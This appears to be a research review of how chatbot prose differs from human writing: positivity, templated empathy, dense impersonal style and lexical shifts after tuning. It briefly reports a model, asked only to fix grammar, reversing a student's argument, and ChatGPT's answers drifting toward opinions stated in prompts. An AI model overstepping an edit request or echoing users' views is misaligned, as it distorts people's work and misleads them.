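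Simulated chats may exaggerate how positive a chatbot is with a human partner. When Bian and colleagues added participants to chats simulated with one small Llama model, positivity rose steadily in groups of more than five. They suggest that each agreeable message prompts another. Their comparison with human chats is also only loosely matched, since many of the simulated chats were about debate topics, while the crowd workers made small talk or discussed things they had just read. Bian and colleagues point to preference tuning as a likely cause of the positivity, because raters' preferred answers in two datasets were more positive than the rejected ones.

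*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) has the most closely matched comparison of human and AI discussions. It uses 120 Reddit threads, with 48,315 human comments, written before ChatGPT was in wide use. GPT-5.2 wrote new comments on the same posts under two main conditions. "Generic" agents received no description of who they were, while "persona" agents received an age, a gender, a description of a writing style and five real comments as samples.

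The human comments averaged 0.14 on VADER, so they leaned positive, as the Pollyanna hypothesis predicts. Generic agents averaged 0.29 and persona agents 0.22. The standard deviation among the human threads was 0.12, so the generic agents scored somewhat more than one standard deviation above the human average, and the persona agents about two thirds of one.

Generic comments averaged 79 words, compared with 34 for human comments, and the extra length could raise their VADER scores. Persona comments averaged 36 words, and their scores still exceeded the human scores by roughly half as much as the generic comments' did. This remaining difference is good evidence of a more positive tone, because the persona comments were close to the human ones in both topic and length.

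A higher VADER score can come from more praise or less abuse. Part of the gap is probably due to the models being less hostile, since a toxicity classifier gave the human comments an average score of 0.108 and the models' comments only about 0.03. The gap might also be smaller on a forum gentler than Reddit. Giving the agents 25 human comments to read first, instead of none, brought their tone only slightly closer to people's.

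Chakraborty and colleagues also examined 485 threads from Moltbook, a site where AI agents write all the posts. Those threads were even more positive, and less toxic. The agents run on many models, so the pattern probably isn't unique to GPT-5.2, although Moltbook's topics differ from Reddit's.

### Responding to the reader's feelings

A chatbot usually has no experiences of its own to describe, so much of its emotional language is about the user's. Sandler and colleagues found a sign of this in pronouns, with ChatGPT using "you" and "we" more than people did and "I" less. The difference on the LIWC index built from these pronouns was 1.25 standard deviations, far larger than the difference in tone.

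The claim that ChatGPT uses three times as many empathy words as people comes from *Words Apart*, a Harvard student project by Shemer and Vaneck that compared ten years of human writing online with ChatGPT's answers. The students also found that ChatGPT speaks less about itself and its experiences, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) in *People Are Not Starting to Write Like ChatGPT*, a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan. Blizovsky notes that the two kinds of text are hard to compare, since a Reddit user may be explaining an engine while a ChatGPT user wants help with a CV. Requests for help also call for more sympathy than most Reddit posts do. It is plausible that ChatGPT uses more empathy words than people, but a news article about a student project is weak evidence for the exact figure.

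There is better evidence that chatbots express empathy in a narrow range of ways. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted the language of empathy into ten tactics, such as validating someone's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. They applied the scheme to 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. A single template (a set sequence of tactics) matched 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% in a separate sample held back for testing. Where it matched, it covered most of the reply. The human replies were more diverse.

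Readers may notice repetition in the structure of replies more than a narrow range in the feelings they name. A reply that acknowledges a reader's distress, restates it and offers reassurance can be comforting once, but the tenth with the same structure sounds formulaic.

Ratings of empathy are a poor substitute for such counts. Quartz (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with doctors' answers on Reddit. Health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 4.6% of the doctors' as empathetic or very empathetic. But ChatGPT's median answer had 211 words and the doctors' had 52, so the raters may have been responding partly to the apparent effort in the longer answers.

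#### Anger, disgust and the "tone floor"

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) examined which emotions two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, express when they reply to emotional Reddit-style messages. A larger Qwen model classified the replies. With no system prompt, only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry messages were angry, and 16% of Llama's. For disgust, the figures were 14% and 8%. Replies to joyful messages were joyful far more often, at 81% for Qwen3-4B and 58% for Llama.

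Zhang and Zhong then added the line "You are very emotional" to the system prompt. Anger fell to 9% for Qwen3-4B and rose only to 20% for Llama. The share of sad messages that received a sad reply rose much more, from 56% to 95% for Qwen3-4B and from 49% to 82% for Llama. But the models also replied sadly to more messages that weren't sad. About half of their sad replies had answered a sad message before the change, and only about 15% did afterwards. Telling the models to stay calm and composed changed much less, presumably because their replies were already calm.

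The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether the low rate of anger is specific to chatbots. A friend who hears an angry story about a landlord may well also answer with sympathy or a practical suggestion. The emotion labels are also unreliable. One message, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", is labeled sad. A Qwen model both labeled the messages and judged the replies, so its mistakes could affect both sides of the comparison.

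In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative versions and found that the answers were rarely negative, whatever the tone of the question. Bardol describes this as a "tone floor", and it seems to be another sign that the model avoids expressing negative feeling.

The experiment measured the position each answer took more than its emotion. GPT-4 rated its own answers and was told to judge whether each took an "affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question". An answer that coffee does improve concentration would therefore count as positive, and one that it doesn't as negative, however cheerful or gloomy the wording. The "negative" questions were often merely sceptical, such as "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration." The reported figures also conflict, since the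 text gives 14 negative answers to the 52 negative questions, or 27%, while the accompanying table gives 11.5%. The experiment is therefore not good evidence for the tone floor, though it may exist.

### When models play patients

In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots playing patients were the opposite of unnaturally cheerful, which suggests that chatbots can write about unpleasant feelings. Medical schools train students with simulated patients, actors who play someone ill, and some now use language models too. The researchers took 21 interviews between clinicians and actors about breathing problems, with 1,095 exchanges in all. They gave the clinicians' lines one by one to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each model answer as the patient.

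An emotion classifier then sorted the replies. The models' figures here are averages:

| Emotion | Actors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.3% | 51.0% |
| Disgust | 13.5% | 20.4% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 13.8% |
| Fear | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Fear was more than three times as common in the models' replies as in the actors'. The overall difference between models and actors was small by the usual standard (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.13 to 0.14), but it appeared in every setting the researchers tried. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the actors' share of neutral replies, differing by 11 percentage points, and the older Mixtral 8x7B was furthest away, at 28.

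Some of this may come from the measurement. Several models gave much longer answers than the actors, who averaged 13 words. But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter than the actors' and its share of neutral replies still differed from theirs by 22 points. The classifier may also have confused symptoms with feelings. It could easily label a flat description of green phlegm as disgust, which might explain why disgust was the actors' most common emotion after neutral. The researchers did not check the classifier's results against the judgement of clinicians or actors.

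Another possible explanation is the prompt, which instructed each model to play a medical patient and included a profile that annotators had compiled from the original interview. One profile listed a cough that was "always pretty bad", trouble breathing, poor sleep and a father's heart attack. An actor had revealed these facts gradually during the interview, but the model received all of them at every turn. It also received a running summary of the patient's condition, including their emotional state, so its input repeatedly described someone who was unwell and possibly upset.

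The role also changes whose feelings are at issue, since an assistant is normally expected to comfort someone else, while a patient describes their own trouble. If models tend to overplay whatever feeling a role calls for, they could produce reassurance as assistants and fear as patients. There are hints of this tendency in other studies. In Sandler and colleagues' dialogues, a person assigned the emotion "furious" wrote of being "extremely upset", while ChatGPT wrote that it was "absolutely furious". Zhang and Zhong's models, when told to be emotional, responded sorrowfully to nearly everyone. None of these studies tested the idea directly, which would require giving one model the same facts in several roles and comparing its writing in each role with that of people in the same role.

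The layout of a question can reverse an emotional pattern. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how happy or unhappy they would feel about winning or losing sums between 20 pence and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The answers measure how models describe feelings and aren't evidence that they have any. When each sum came in a separate prompt, eight of nine tuned models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale, but large losses only about halfway down the negative side. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally intensely.

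Marks and Vollberg then gave two of the models all the sums in a single prompt. The difference between gains and losses disappeared for GPT-5 Nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5, which now rated losses as slightly stronger. With separate prompts, Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, also favoured gains, rating a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. The researchers call this result preliminary because it comes from one model in an earlier dataset. If it holds up, at least some of the positive bias is present before tuning.

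## Impersonality: dense nouns and an absent writer

Impersonal writing reveals little about the writer and usually doesn't address the reader. Its main grammatical signs are many nominalizations, few first-person references, few markers of opinion or doubt (such as "I think" and "probably"), and few appeals to the reader, such as questions.

These signs often occur together, but they don't have to. "I have no recollection of any authorisation for the demolition" has an "I" and three nominalizations, while "It rained all night and the river rose" has neither. Chatbot prose could therefore pack a lot of information into its nouns without hiding the writer, or hide the writer without using dense nouns.

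### From involved to informational writing

Researchers usually measure both with the features Douglas Biber used in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*. Reinhart and colleagues used a set of 66. Most are grammatical, such as pronouns, tenses, passives, contractions and types of clause. A program identifies each word's grammatical role, then counts how often each feature occurs per 1,000 words.

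Biber looked for features that rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to have many uses of "I", "you" and "private" verbs such as "think" and "know", but fewer nouns and shorter words. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related counts to a few scales, which he called dimensions. The main one runs from involved, meaning personal and interactive, to informational. A phone call between friends is near the involved end, and an official report near the informational end.

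An involved sentence might read, "I'm really annoyed because they've cancelled our swimming class and nobody told us." An informational version would be, "The cancellation of the swimming class without prior notification of participants has caused considerable disappointment." Counting some of Biber's features in each gives:

| Feature | Involved | Informational |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 3 (I, our, us) | 0 |
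| Other pronouns | 2 (they, nobody) | 0 |
| Contractions | 2 (I'm, they've) | 0 |
| Emphatics | 1 (really) | 0 |
| "Because" | 1 | 0 |
| Nominalizations | 0 | 3 (cancellation, notification, disappointment) |
| Adjectives before a noun | 0 | 2 (prior, considerable) |
| Prepositional phrases | 0 | 3 |
| Average word length | 5.2 letters | 7.1 letters |

The involved sentence mentions someone who is annoyed, someone who cancelled the class and a group that heard nothing about it. The informational sentence mentions only "participants". Its subject is an event, and the annoyance has become a "disappointment" not attributed to anyone in particular.

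Strictly, nominalizations count towards a different dimension in Biber's scheme, one that contrasts explicit reference ("the Tuesday class at the town pool") with reference that depends on the situation ("that one over there"). *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reproduces Biber's figures, which give nominalizations a moderate weight of 0.36 on this dimension. Later researchers often also treat nominalizations as a sign of dense, informational prose.

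*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* tested 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Most moved English texts towards both informational writing and explicit reference. The second halves of the human texts were also on average 1.5 points more informational than the first halves. To allow for this, the benchmark compares each model's continuation with the human second half.

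### Six models and 12,000 human texts

The most detailed figures come from the parallel corpus that Reinhart and colleagues built. It contains 12,000 human texts, 2,000 each of academic papers, news articles, fiction, podcast transcripts, blog posts, and television and film scripts. The models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers repeated the exercise with another 12,000 texts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has gaps because its publisher removes ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons.

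The table gives the human rate for some of the features and each model's rate as a multiple of it. Both Llama columns are for the larger, 70-billion-parameter version.

| Feature | People, per 1,000 words | GPT-4o | Llama 3, tuned | Llama 3, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Paired words or phrases ("nouns and verbs") | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
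| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| First-person pronouns | 35.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Second-person pronouns | 15.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Agentless passives ("the task was done") | 7.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A present participial clause is an "-ing" clause attached to a sentence. This GPT-4o sentence has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." In 500 words, GPT-4o used four or five of these clauses, and people used about one. GPT-4o also used about sixteen nominalizations, compared with about seven for people.

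GPT-4o's continuations were denser and less personal than human prose. The tuned Llama's continuations were also denser, but they used "I" and "we" slightly more than people did and had many more contractions. All four tuned models used more nominalizations and participial clauses than people did, so density is the more general trait. Impersonality is more typical of the GPT-4o models, at least when a model is imitating a human text.

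The larger models did not write more like people. The larger tuned Llama used participial clauses at 2.6 times the human rate, compared with 2.2 times for the smaller one, and GPT-4o overused them more than GPT-4o Mini did.

#### How the base models compare

The Llama base models were closer to human rates overall. Going by the published figures, the larger base model was closer than its tuned version on 40 of the 66 features, further away on 23, and tied on three. The difference was greatest for the features that make prose dense. Tuning took nominalizations from 9% below the human rate to 51% above it, and participial clauses from almost exactly the human rate to more than twice that rate.

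The base Llama model used first-person pronouns 27% more than people did, and the tuned model only 8% more. Tuning made Llama's writing less personal, but it also brought its use of these pronouns closer to that of human writers. Second-person pronouns fell from 10% above the human rate to 19% below it. The Llama results are therefore good evidence that tuning makes prose dense, but weaker evidence that it makes prose impersonal.

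Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuning trains models to write in a dense, noun-heavy style and limits their ability to imitate other styles. As in the OLMo comparison, only the tuned models received an instruction to continue the text. The request to match the style seems unlikely to have doubled the number of participial clauses, but the instruction could account for part of the gap.

#### Telling the texts apart

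The researchers then trained a classifier to identify who wrote each text using only Biber's features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven possible sources. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. It classified 4.2% of the models' texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as a model's.

Classifiers that had to distinguish human texts from those of a single model did much better, typically with an accuracy of 93–98%, even for the base models. A simpler classifier, which could only add up the evidence from each feature, was still more than 90% accurate for the tuned models but only about 75% accurate for the base models. The base models' texts therefore differ from human texts mainly in how they combine features, since they use most features about as often as people do.

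The classifiers did not transfer well when Reinhart and colleagues tried them on abstracts of scientific papers, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5. Those trained to recognise tuned models scored between 61% and 71%, and those trained on the Llama base models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. The tuned models' writing evidently shares some features with that of GPT-3.5, which none of the classifiers had been trained on. But the signs of chatbot writing also depend on the kind of text.

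#### "Camaraderie" and "tapestry"

The models overused some words far more than any grammatical feature. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, "tapestry" 155 times, "intricate" 119 times, "underscore" 107 times and "unspoken" 102 times. GPT-4o Mini overused similar words, including "palpable" at 145 times the human rate. The smaller tuned Llama used "unease" 101 times as often as people did. GPT-4o used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

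Such multiples are possible because people seldom use these words. If people used a word twice in a million words and GPT-4o used it 162 times as often, GPT-4o would use it only about once in 3,000 words. Readers notice these words because they turn up in the wrong places. "Tapestry" might suit a novel, but it is odd in a news report. *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (Reinhart, 2025) notes that the collection's fiction is out of copyright and typically dates from before the 1930s, so the human texts also underrepresent the vocabulary of recent novels.

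### Student essays

The grammatical counts show how often a writer uses "we" but not what the word is used for. Feng Jiang and Ken Hyland, two linguists who study academic writing, checked each case by hand. They took 145 argumentative essays by British students and had GPT-4 write 145 on the same topics, which included boxing, fox hunting and the lottery. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) counts engagement markers, which bring the reader into the text. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) counts stance markers, which express the writer's opinion, certainty or presence.

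| Marker, per 1,000 words | Students | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **All engagement markers** | **16.99** | **5.40** |
| Mentions of the reader ("we", "you") | 6.39 | 2.20 |
| Directives ("consider", "we need to") | 6.12 | 1.84 |
| Appeals to shared knowledge ("of course", "traditionally") | 1.59 | 1.28 |
| Questions | 1.72 | 0.08 |
| Personal asides | 1.17 | 0 |
| **All stance markers** | **37.55** | **12.26** |
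| Hedges ("probably", "in my view") | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Boosters, which add certainty | 9.88 | 3.05 |
| Attitude markers, such as words of surprise | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mention ("I", "my") | 3.20 | 0.08 |

The students' writing contained 134 questions and ChatGPT's contained six. One student wrote, "Should they have the right to “buy” themselves a baby? I think so." The students also made 91 personal asides, such as "(hopefully in the near future)", while ChatGPT's writing had none. ChatGPT referred to itself six times in about 73,000 words.

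Appeals to shared knowledge were nearly as common in ChatGPT's essays as in the students', but almost all of ChatGPT's concerned custom or what is typical, as in "traditionally". A third of the students' appeals, but none of ChatGPT's, used "of course" or "obviously" to present a step in the argument as something the reader already accepts.

Hedges serve different purposes in essays and in feedback, which may explain why models used few in the essays but hedged more than people in the studies of politeness. In feedback on a poem, "perhaps" protects the poet's feelings, while in an essay on Europe, "it is probably true to say" marks a claim as the writer's own judgement. Models seem to hedge often to protect feelings and rarely to mark a claim as their own judgement, although no study here tested one model on both tasks.

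How impersonal ChatGPT's essays seem also depends on which human writers they are compared with. Jiang and Hyland report that published research articles have fewer engagement markers than either ChatGPT's or the students' essays, so by that standard ChatGPT addresses its reader fairly often. Research articles have more stance markers than ChatGPT's essays but fewer than the students', so ChatGPT expresses little opinion even by academic standards. Jiang and Hyland acknowledge that the students, as beginners, may have overused both kinds of marker.

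The request could also have made ChatGPT's essays more impersonal, because it described the model as competent in academic writing, which may discourage asides and "I think so". The request for essays on transport was for 16 at once, which could have made them more alike. The students' essays are also old, since one mentions the future completion of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994. The count of the students' mentions of the reader is unreliable, since it is 499 overall but 799 in the breakdown by pronoun. These problems probably don't explain a ratio of 134 questions to six.

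In *AI or student writing?*, Goulart, Matte and colleagues (2024) compared essays, critiques and personal narratives by students and ChatGPT. They too found ChatGPT's texts more informational and less involved, with fewer personal references. One likely reason, described in a guide from VU Amsterdam, is that the students mixed purposes within an essay, telling a story or drawing a comparison to make their point, while ChatGPT mostly argued or explained. Writers have fewer reasons to use "I" in an essay without stories, whatever their grammatical habits.

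*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) adds expert writing to the comparison to test whether ChatGPT writes like an expert and differs from students only because they write informally. The models' texts were denser than both the students' and the experts', with longer words and more nominalizations and present participles. Students' reports from before the arrival of chatbots were less formal than expert writing tends to be, with more first-person pronouns, contractions and words such as "well" and "anyway".

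### What a different request can change

If chatbots write impersonally only because nobody asks them not to, a better prompt should make their writing more personal. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of prompt to have ChatGPT-3.5 write on the topics of 50 student essays and the openings of 50 Wikipedia articles. The plain prompts said "Write a college argumentative essay" or "Write a Wikipedia article". The others told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student, or to write an encyclopedia page, and asked for 1,000 words.

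The researchers compared how often each text used 27 common function words, such as "the", "not" and "that", whose use depends little on the topic. They then reduced the counts to two main scales. The human essays and Wikipedia articles differed clearly on both.

ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia pages differed much less than the human ones. With the requests for 1,000 words, they did not differ significantly on the main scale (p = 0.697), even though ChatGPT was supposed to write the first as a student and the second as an encyclopedist. With the plain requests they differed (p < 0.001), but by less than the human texts. Its essays then resembled human Wikipedia articles, and its own Wikipedia articles were even less like human essays. Under both requests, ChatGPT's texts were more like each other than like the human texts.

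The request therefore changed how far ChatGPT adapted to the register, but did not remove its general style. This change can't be attributed to the role-play, because the requests also asked for different lengths. Dentella and colleagues chose not to try many requests and keep the most successful, a practice they compare to running analyses until one gives the desired result. Their approach is sensible for studying ordinary use, but two similar requests, neither of which asked for a personal or informal style, can't show the limit of what a model can do.

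In an analysis of Biber's features in the longer texts, both kinds of ChatGPT text resembled human Wikipedia articles on a scale of information density. Another scale separated ChatGPT from people in both registers, with nominalizations and paired phrases at ChatGPT's end and adverbs and passives at the human end. The researchers say that earlier studies of human registers do not regularly find this combination. If so, misplaced encyclopedia style does not fully explain how ChatGPT wrote.

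Only two of the 50 most common words in the human texts, "people" and "other", were content words (words such as nouns and adjectives that carry the subject matter). ChatGPT wrote about the same topics, but 18 of its top 50 were content words, including "ethical", "challenges", "impact" and "role".

Other studies also show that the prompt partly determines style. Reinhart and colleagues asked GPT-4o to continue texts in a matching style, but nominalizations still doubled in its continuations. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, replacing a short system prompt with a copy of ChatGPT's long one changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's style so much that its output grouped with that of newer GPT models instead of its own short-prompt output.

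*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written by models had half as many pronouns as essays written by people, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits to a person's essay, models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A chatbot asked to tidy up a personal essay may therefore make it less personal.

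#### Do chatbots lack a reason to address anyone?

Dentella and colleagues attribute these results to ChatGPT's lack of communicative needs. They argue that it has none of its own and can't infer those of its readers, so it doesn't adapt as people do. Jiang and Hyland point to the training data and the statistical method of predicting words, which leave the model without a particular audience to address.

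The Llama results are evidence against these as complete explanations. A base model also predicts words statistically, has no communicative needs, and was trained on the same original data as its tuned version. Yet the Llama base models used nominalizations, participial clauses and passives at close to human rates. Neither study of ChatGPT included a base model, so neither could have shown this. The Llama results may not apply to GPT, and the base models had 500 words of human text to continue, which is easier than starting from a topic as a chatbot does. But if prediction alone made prose dense and impersonal, the base models should have written that way too.

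### Passives, and chatbots that say "I"

School grammars often give the passive as the standard example of impersonal style because it can leave out who did something, as in "mistakes were made", but GPT-4o used these agentless passives about half as often as people did. Dentella and colleagues also found few passives in ChatGPT-3.5's texts, and suggest that this is because style guides advise against them in formal writing. The tuned Llama models used passives nearly as often as people, so the low rate is more characteristic of OpenAI's models in these studies than of chatbots in general.

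An active sentence can still leave people out, because a nominalization can hide the person responsible just as well as a passive can. The sentence about the cancelled swimming class has no passive verb. The tuned Llama also uses an active verb when it writes that "schemes" help "to reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution", but it doesn't mention who cuts down the trees.

This also explains an odd result in the benchmark, where most models moved from "abstract" to "non-abstract" writing. Biber's abstract dimension depends heavily on passives and related constructions, so a text full of abstract nouns like "sustainability" can score as non-abstract if its verbs are active.

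The label "impersonal" is harder to apply to conversation. A chatbot readily writes "I'd suggest waiting a day" and "I'm happy to help you with that", and both count as involved by Biber's measures because they contain pronouns and contractions. Counting only pronouns would correctly show that chatbot conversation is more personal than official prose, but could miss how it still differs from a friend's.

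The difference is whether "I" introduces a suggestion or the speaker's own experience. "I'd suggest waiting a day" means little more than "Wait a day", but "I didn't wait, and mine collapsed" uses something that happened to the speaker as evidence. Biber's features do not separate these uses. Jiang and Hyland's category of personal asides comes closer, but it covers comments of any sort, including those not based on experience.

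A chatbot can write about experience when the text calls for it, although it has no experiences of its own. In one sample from the benchmark, GPT-4.5 continued a memoir about hope. It kept the author's first person and described a husband who fell ill, but it added so many descriptive adjectives that the researchers used the passage as an example of an exaggerated style.

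## Is chatbot style neutral language?

Chatbot prose may be polite, pleasant and impersonal simply because it is plain language with nobody's personality in it. A model learns from millions of writers, so their quirks should cancel out. It has no home town, job or friends to influence its prose, and it usually knows nothing about the person it is answering. If this neutrality hypothesis is right, studies that find extra nominalizations or approval in chatbot prose have only measured how much personality most human writing contains, and tuning is not needed to explain the difference.

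"Neutral" can mean at least four things, however, and each leads to a prediction that could fail:

| Chatbot style is neutral because it is... | If so, we should find that... |
|---|---|
| the average of human writing | chatbots use common features at human rates, and their revisions pull unusual texts towards the middle |
| the standard variety of the language | chatbots use the same words as people who already write formal, standard prose |
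| a style that takes no side | chatbots favour no answer and add no emotional wording |
| what anyone would write when answering strangers | the differences disappear when people and chatbots do the same job |

### The average of human writing

Reinhart and colleagues' tuned Llama models generally matched human rates less well than their base models did, which suggests that chatbots don't write average prose. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) reports a similar result for word order. People tend to put long phrases late in a sentence, as in "She gave to her brother the bicycle that she had ridden to school for years." Models largely do the same, but instruction-tuned models consistently matched people's preferences less well than their base models did, which the researchers had not expected.

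A defender could reply that the average depends on which texts are included. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) argues that models trained mainly on books, academic papers and structured web pages absorb the norms of those registers. This may well make every model somewhat bookish, but it applies to base models too, so it can't explain why tuned models are further from human rates.

An average of human writing should also lie in the middle of it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. They converted every version into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. When the students revised their own essays, the points moved a little, in many directions. The models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, into an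 area of the plot that held no human essays.

That area may still contain plenty of writing by people other than these 86 students, and the numbers represent meaning more than style. But if the models had pulled essays towards the average, outlying essays would have moved inwards from every side.

### Standard English and "exam English"

By default, chatbots write standard English, the variety that schools teach and publishers print. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports an observation that ChatGPT often returns to Standard American English even when asked for British. The choice of a standard is therefore not quite neutral either, since Britain and the United States have different ones.

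Laura Aull, a linguist at the University of Michigan, describes chatbots as writing "exam English", a formal, dense variety long rewarded in academic tests and papers. In a 2026 article republished by the South African technology site Stuff, she argues that after a century and a half of exam English, people have learned to hear it as intelligent, although it is narrower and less readable than the English they actually use. If so, it seems like the default because institutions kept choosing it when they could have chosen another variety.

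Aull's example is two text messages cancelling a Friday night out, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT. The human's is in lower case, uses "ur" and "u", and varies its sentence structure. ChatGPT's has full punctuation and repeats one clause structure four times. The example illustrates ChatGPT's standard spelling and lack of variety, but not density. ChatGPT's message has four uses of "I", three contractions and no nominalizations, so by Biber's measures it is involved writing.

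Standard English can be dense or chatty. "I can't come because my sister's visiting" is as standard as "A family commitment precludes my attendance." Even if chatbots write only standard English, something else must explain which style of it they use.

#### Words that appear after tuning

*Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) is a good test of whether chatbot style is neutral language, because the human texts it used were already formal and standard. The researchers cut 42,000 abstracts of medical papers from 2012 to 2021 in half and had the base and tuned versions of six small open models continue the first half. The models always output their most probable next word. This exaggerates common choices, but it applied to both versions, so it can't explain a difference between them.

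To find words that became too common only after base training, they gave each word a score:

score = min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

T, B and H are the percentages of short text samples that contain the word in continuations written by the tuned model, the base model and humans, respectively. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human samples, 1% of base samples and 4% of tuned samples. The tuned model exceeds both others by 3 points, so the score is 3. If the base model were at 3%, the smaller of the tuned model's two leads would be 1 point, and subtracting the base model's 2-point excess over humans would give −1. A word scores highly only if tuned models overuse it and base models do not.

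The highest-scoring words included "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight", "potential" and "crucial", along with function words such as "these" and "to". Of the top 30 content words, 22 had already appeared in other studies of words that chatbots overuse.

Ming and colleagues then looked up where the words came from. English often has both a plain Germanic word and a grander Romance one, from French or Latin, such as "help" and "assist" or "deep" and "profound". With few exceptions, tuning increased the share of Romance words, such as "nuanced" and "enhance", across word classes and model families. In Llama 3.1, however, the overall share of Romance words fell because the model used fewer nouns and adverbs after tuning, even though a larger share of those were Romance.

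French came to England with a ruling class, and Romance words still sound more formal. Ming and colleagues therefore suggest that tuning may push models towards a "language of prestige", though they say this interpretation needs more evidence. Dividing words into two origins is crude, and medical abstracts are only one kind of text. They also compared word origins between base and tuned models, so their comparison does not show that the tuned models used more Romance words than the human scientists did.

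Still, the base models continued the same formal, standard abstracts and used fewer Romance words than the tuned models, so the standard variety can't account for the change. Something in tuning caused it, although the study can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning.

Other languages provide a further check, because each has its own standard. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news text with human writing. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. It would be a strange coincidence if so many separate standards all favoured the same verb more than journalists writing in those languages do. A likelier explanation is that tuning data are largely in English and models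 carry the words they overuse in English into other languages.

### Taking no side

A text can be neutral in stance, by not choosing between answers, or neutral in wording, by not using words to praise, blame or express feeling. "Some engineers blame the dam and others disagree" is neutral in both ways. "This heartbreaking disaster has inspired passionate voices on every side" also takes no side, but its wording is emotional.

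Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays were more often neutral when people let a chatbot write for them. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o Mini and told the other 45 to write without AI. Of the 55, 28 wrote most or all of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for example, would rise to about 34%.

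Relying on the model may well have made the essays more neutral, but the experiment can't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned only access to the model and participants chose how much to rely on it. People without strong views about money may have been more likely both to write a neutral essay and to let a chatbot write it. The study also used only one question, to which "up to a point" is a natural answer, and a model that is now old.

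Other signs also suggest that models avoid committing themselves. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, reports hedges such as "It depends on the situation". But ChatGPT's answers also tended to move towards an opinion stated in the prompt, so they were not impartial, even though they were noncommittal. Gemini's answers did this much less.

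When models revised the essays about self-driving cars, they made the wording more emotional. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon. Students who revised their own drafts typically changed the frequency of words for each emotion by less than 5%. The models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, which the paper's introduction exaggerates as roughly doubling both. Part of the increase may be a side effect of denser prose, because the models also replaced many pronouns with nouns and adjectives, which are more likely to be in the lexicon.

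The revisions were not always neutral in stance, either. They tended to favour self-driving cars, according to Abdulhai and colleagues. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, asked to edit for grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. This reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed.

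The same paper compares human and AI-written peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. The AI-written reviews were slightly more favourable, with an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for the human-written reviews.

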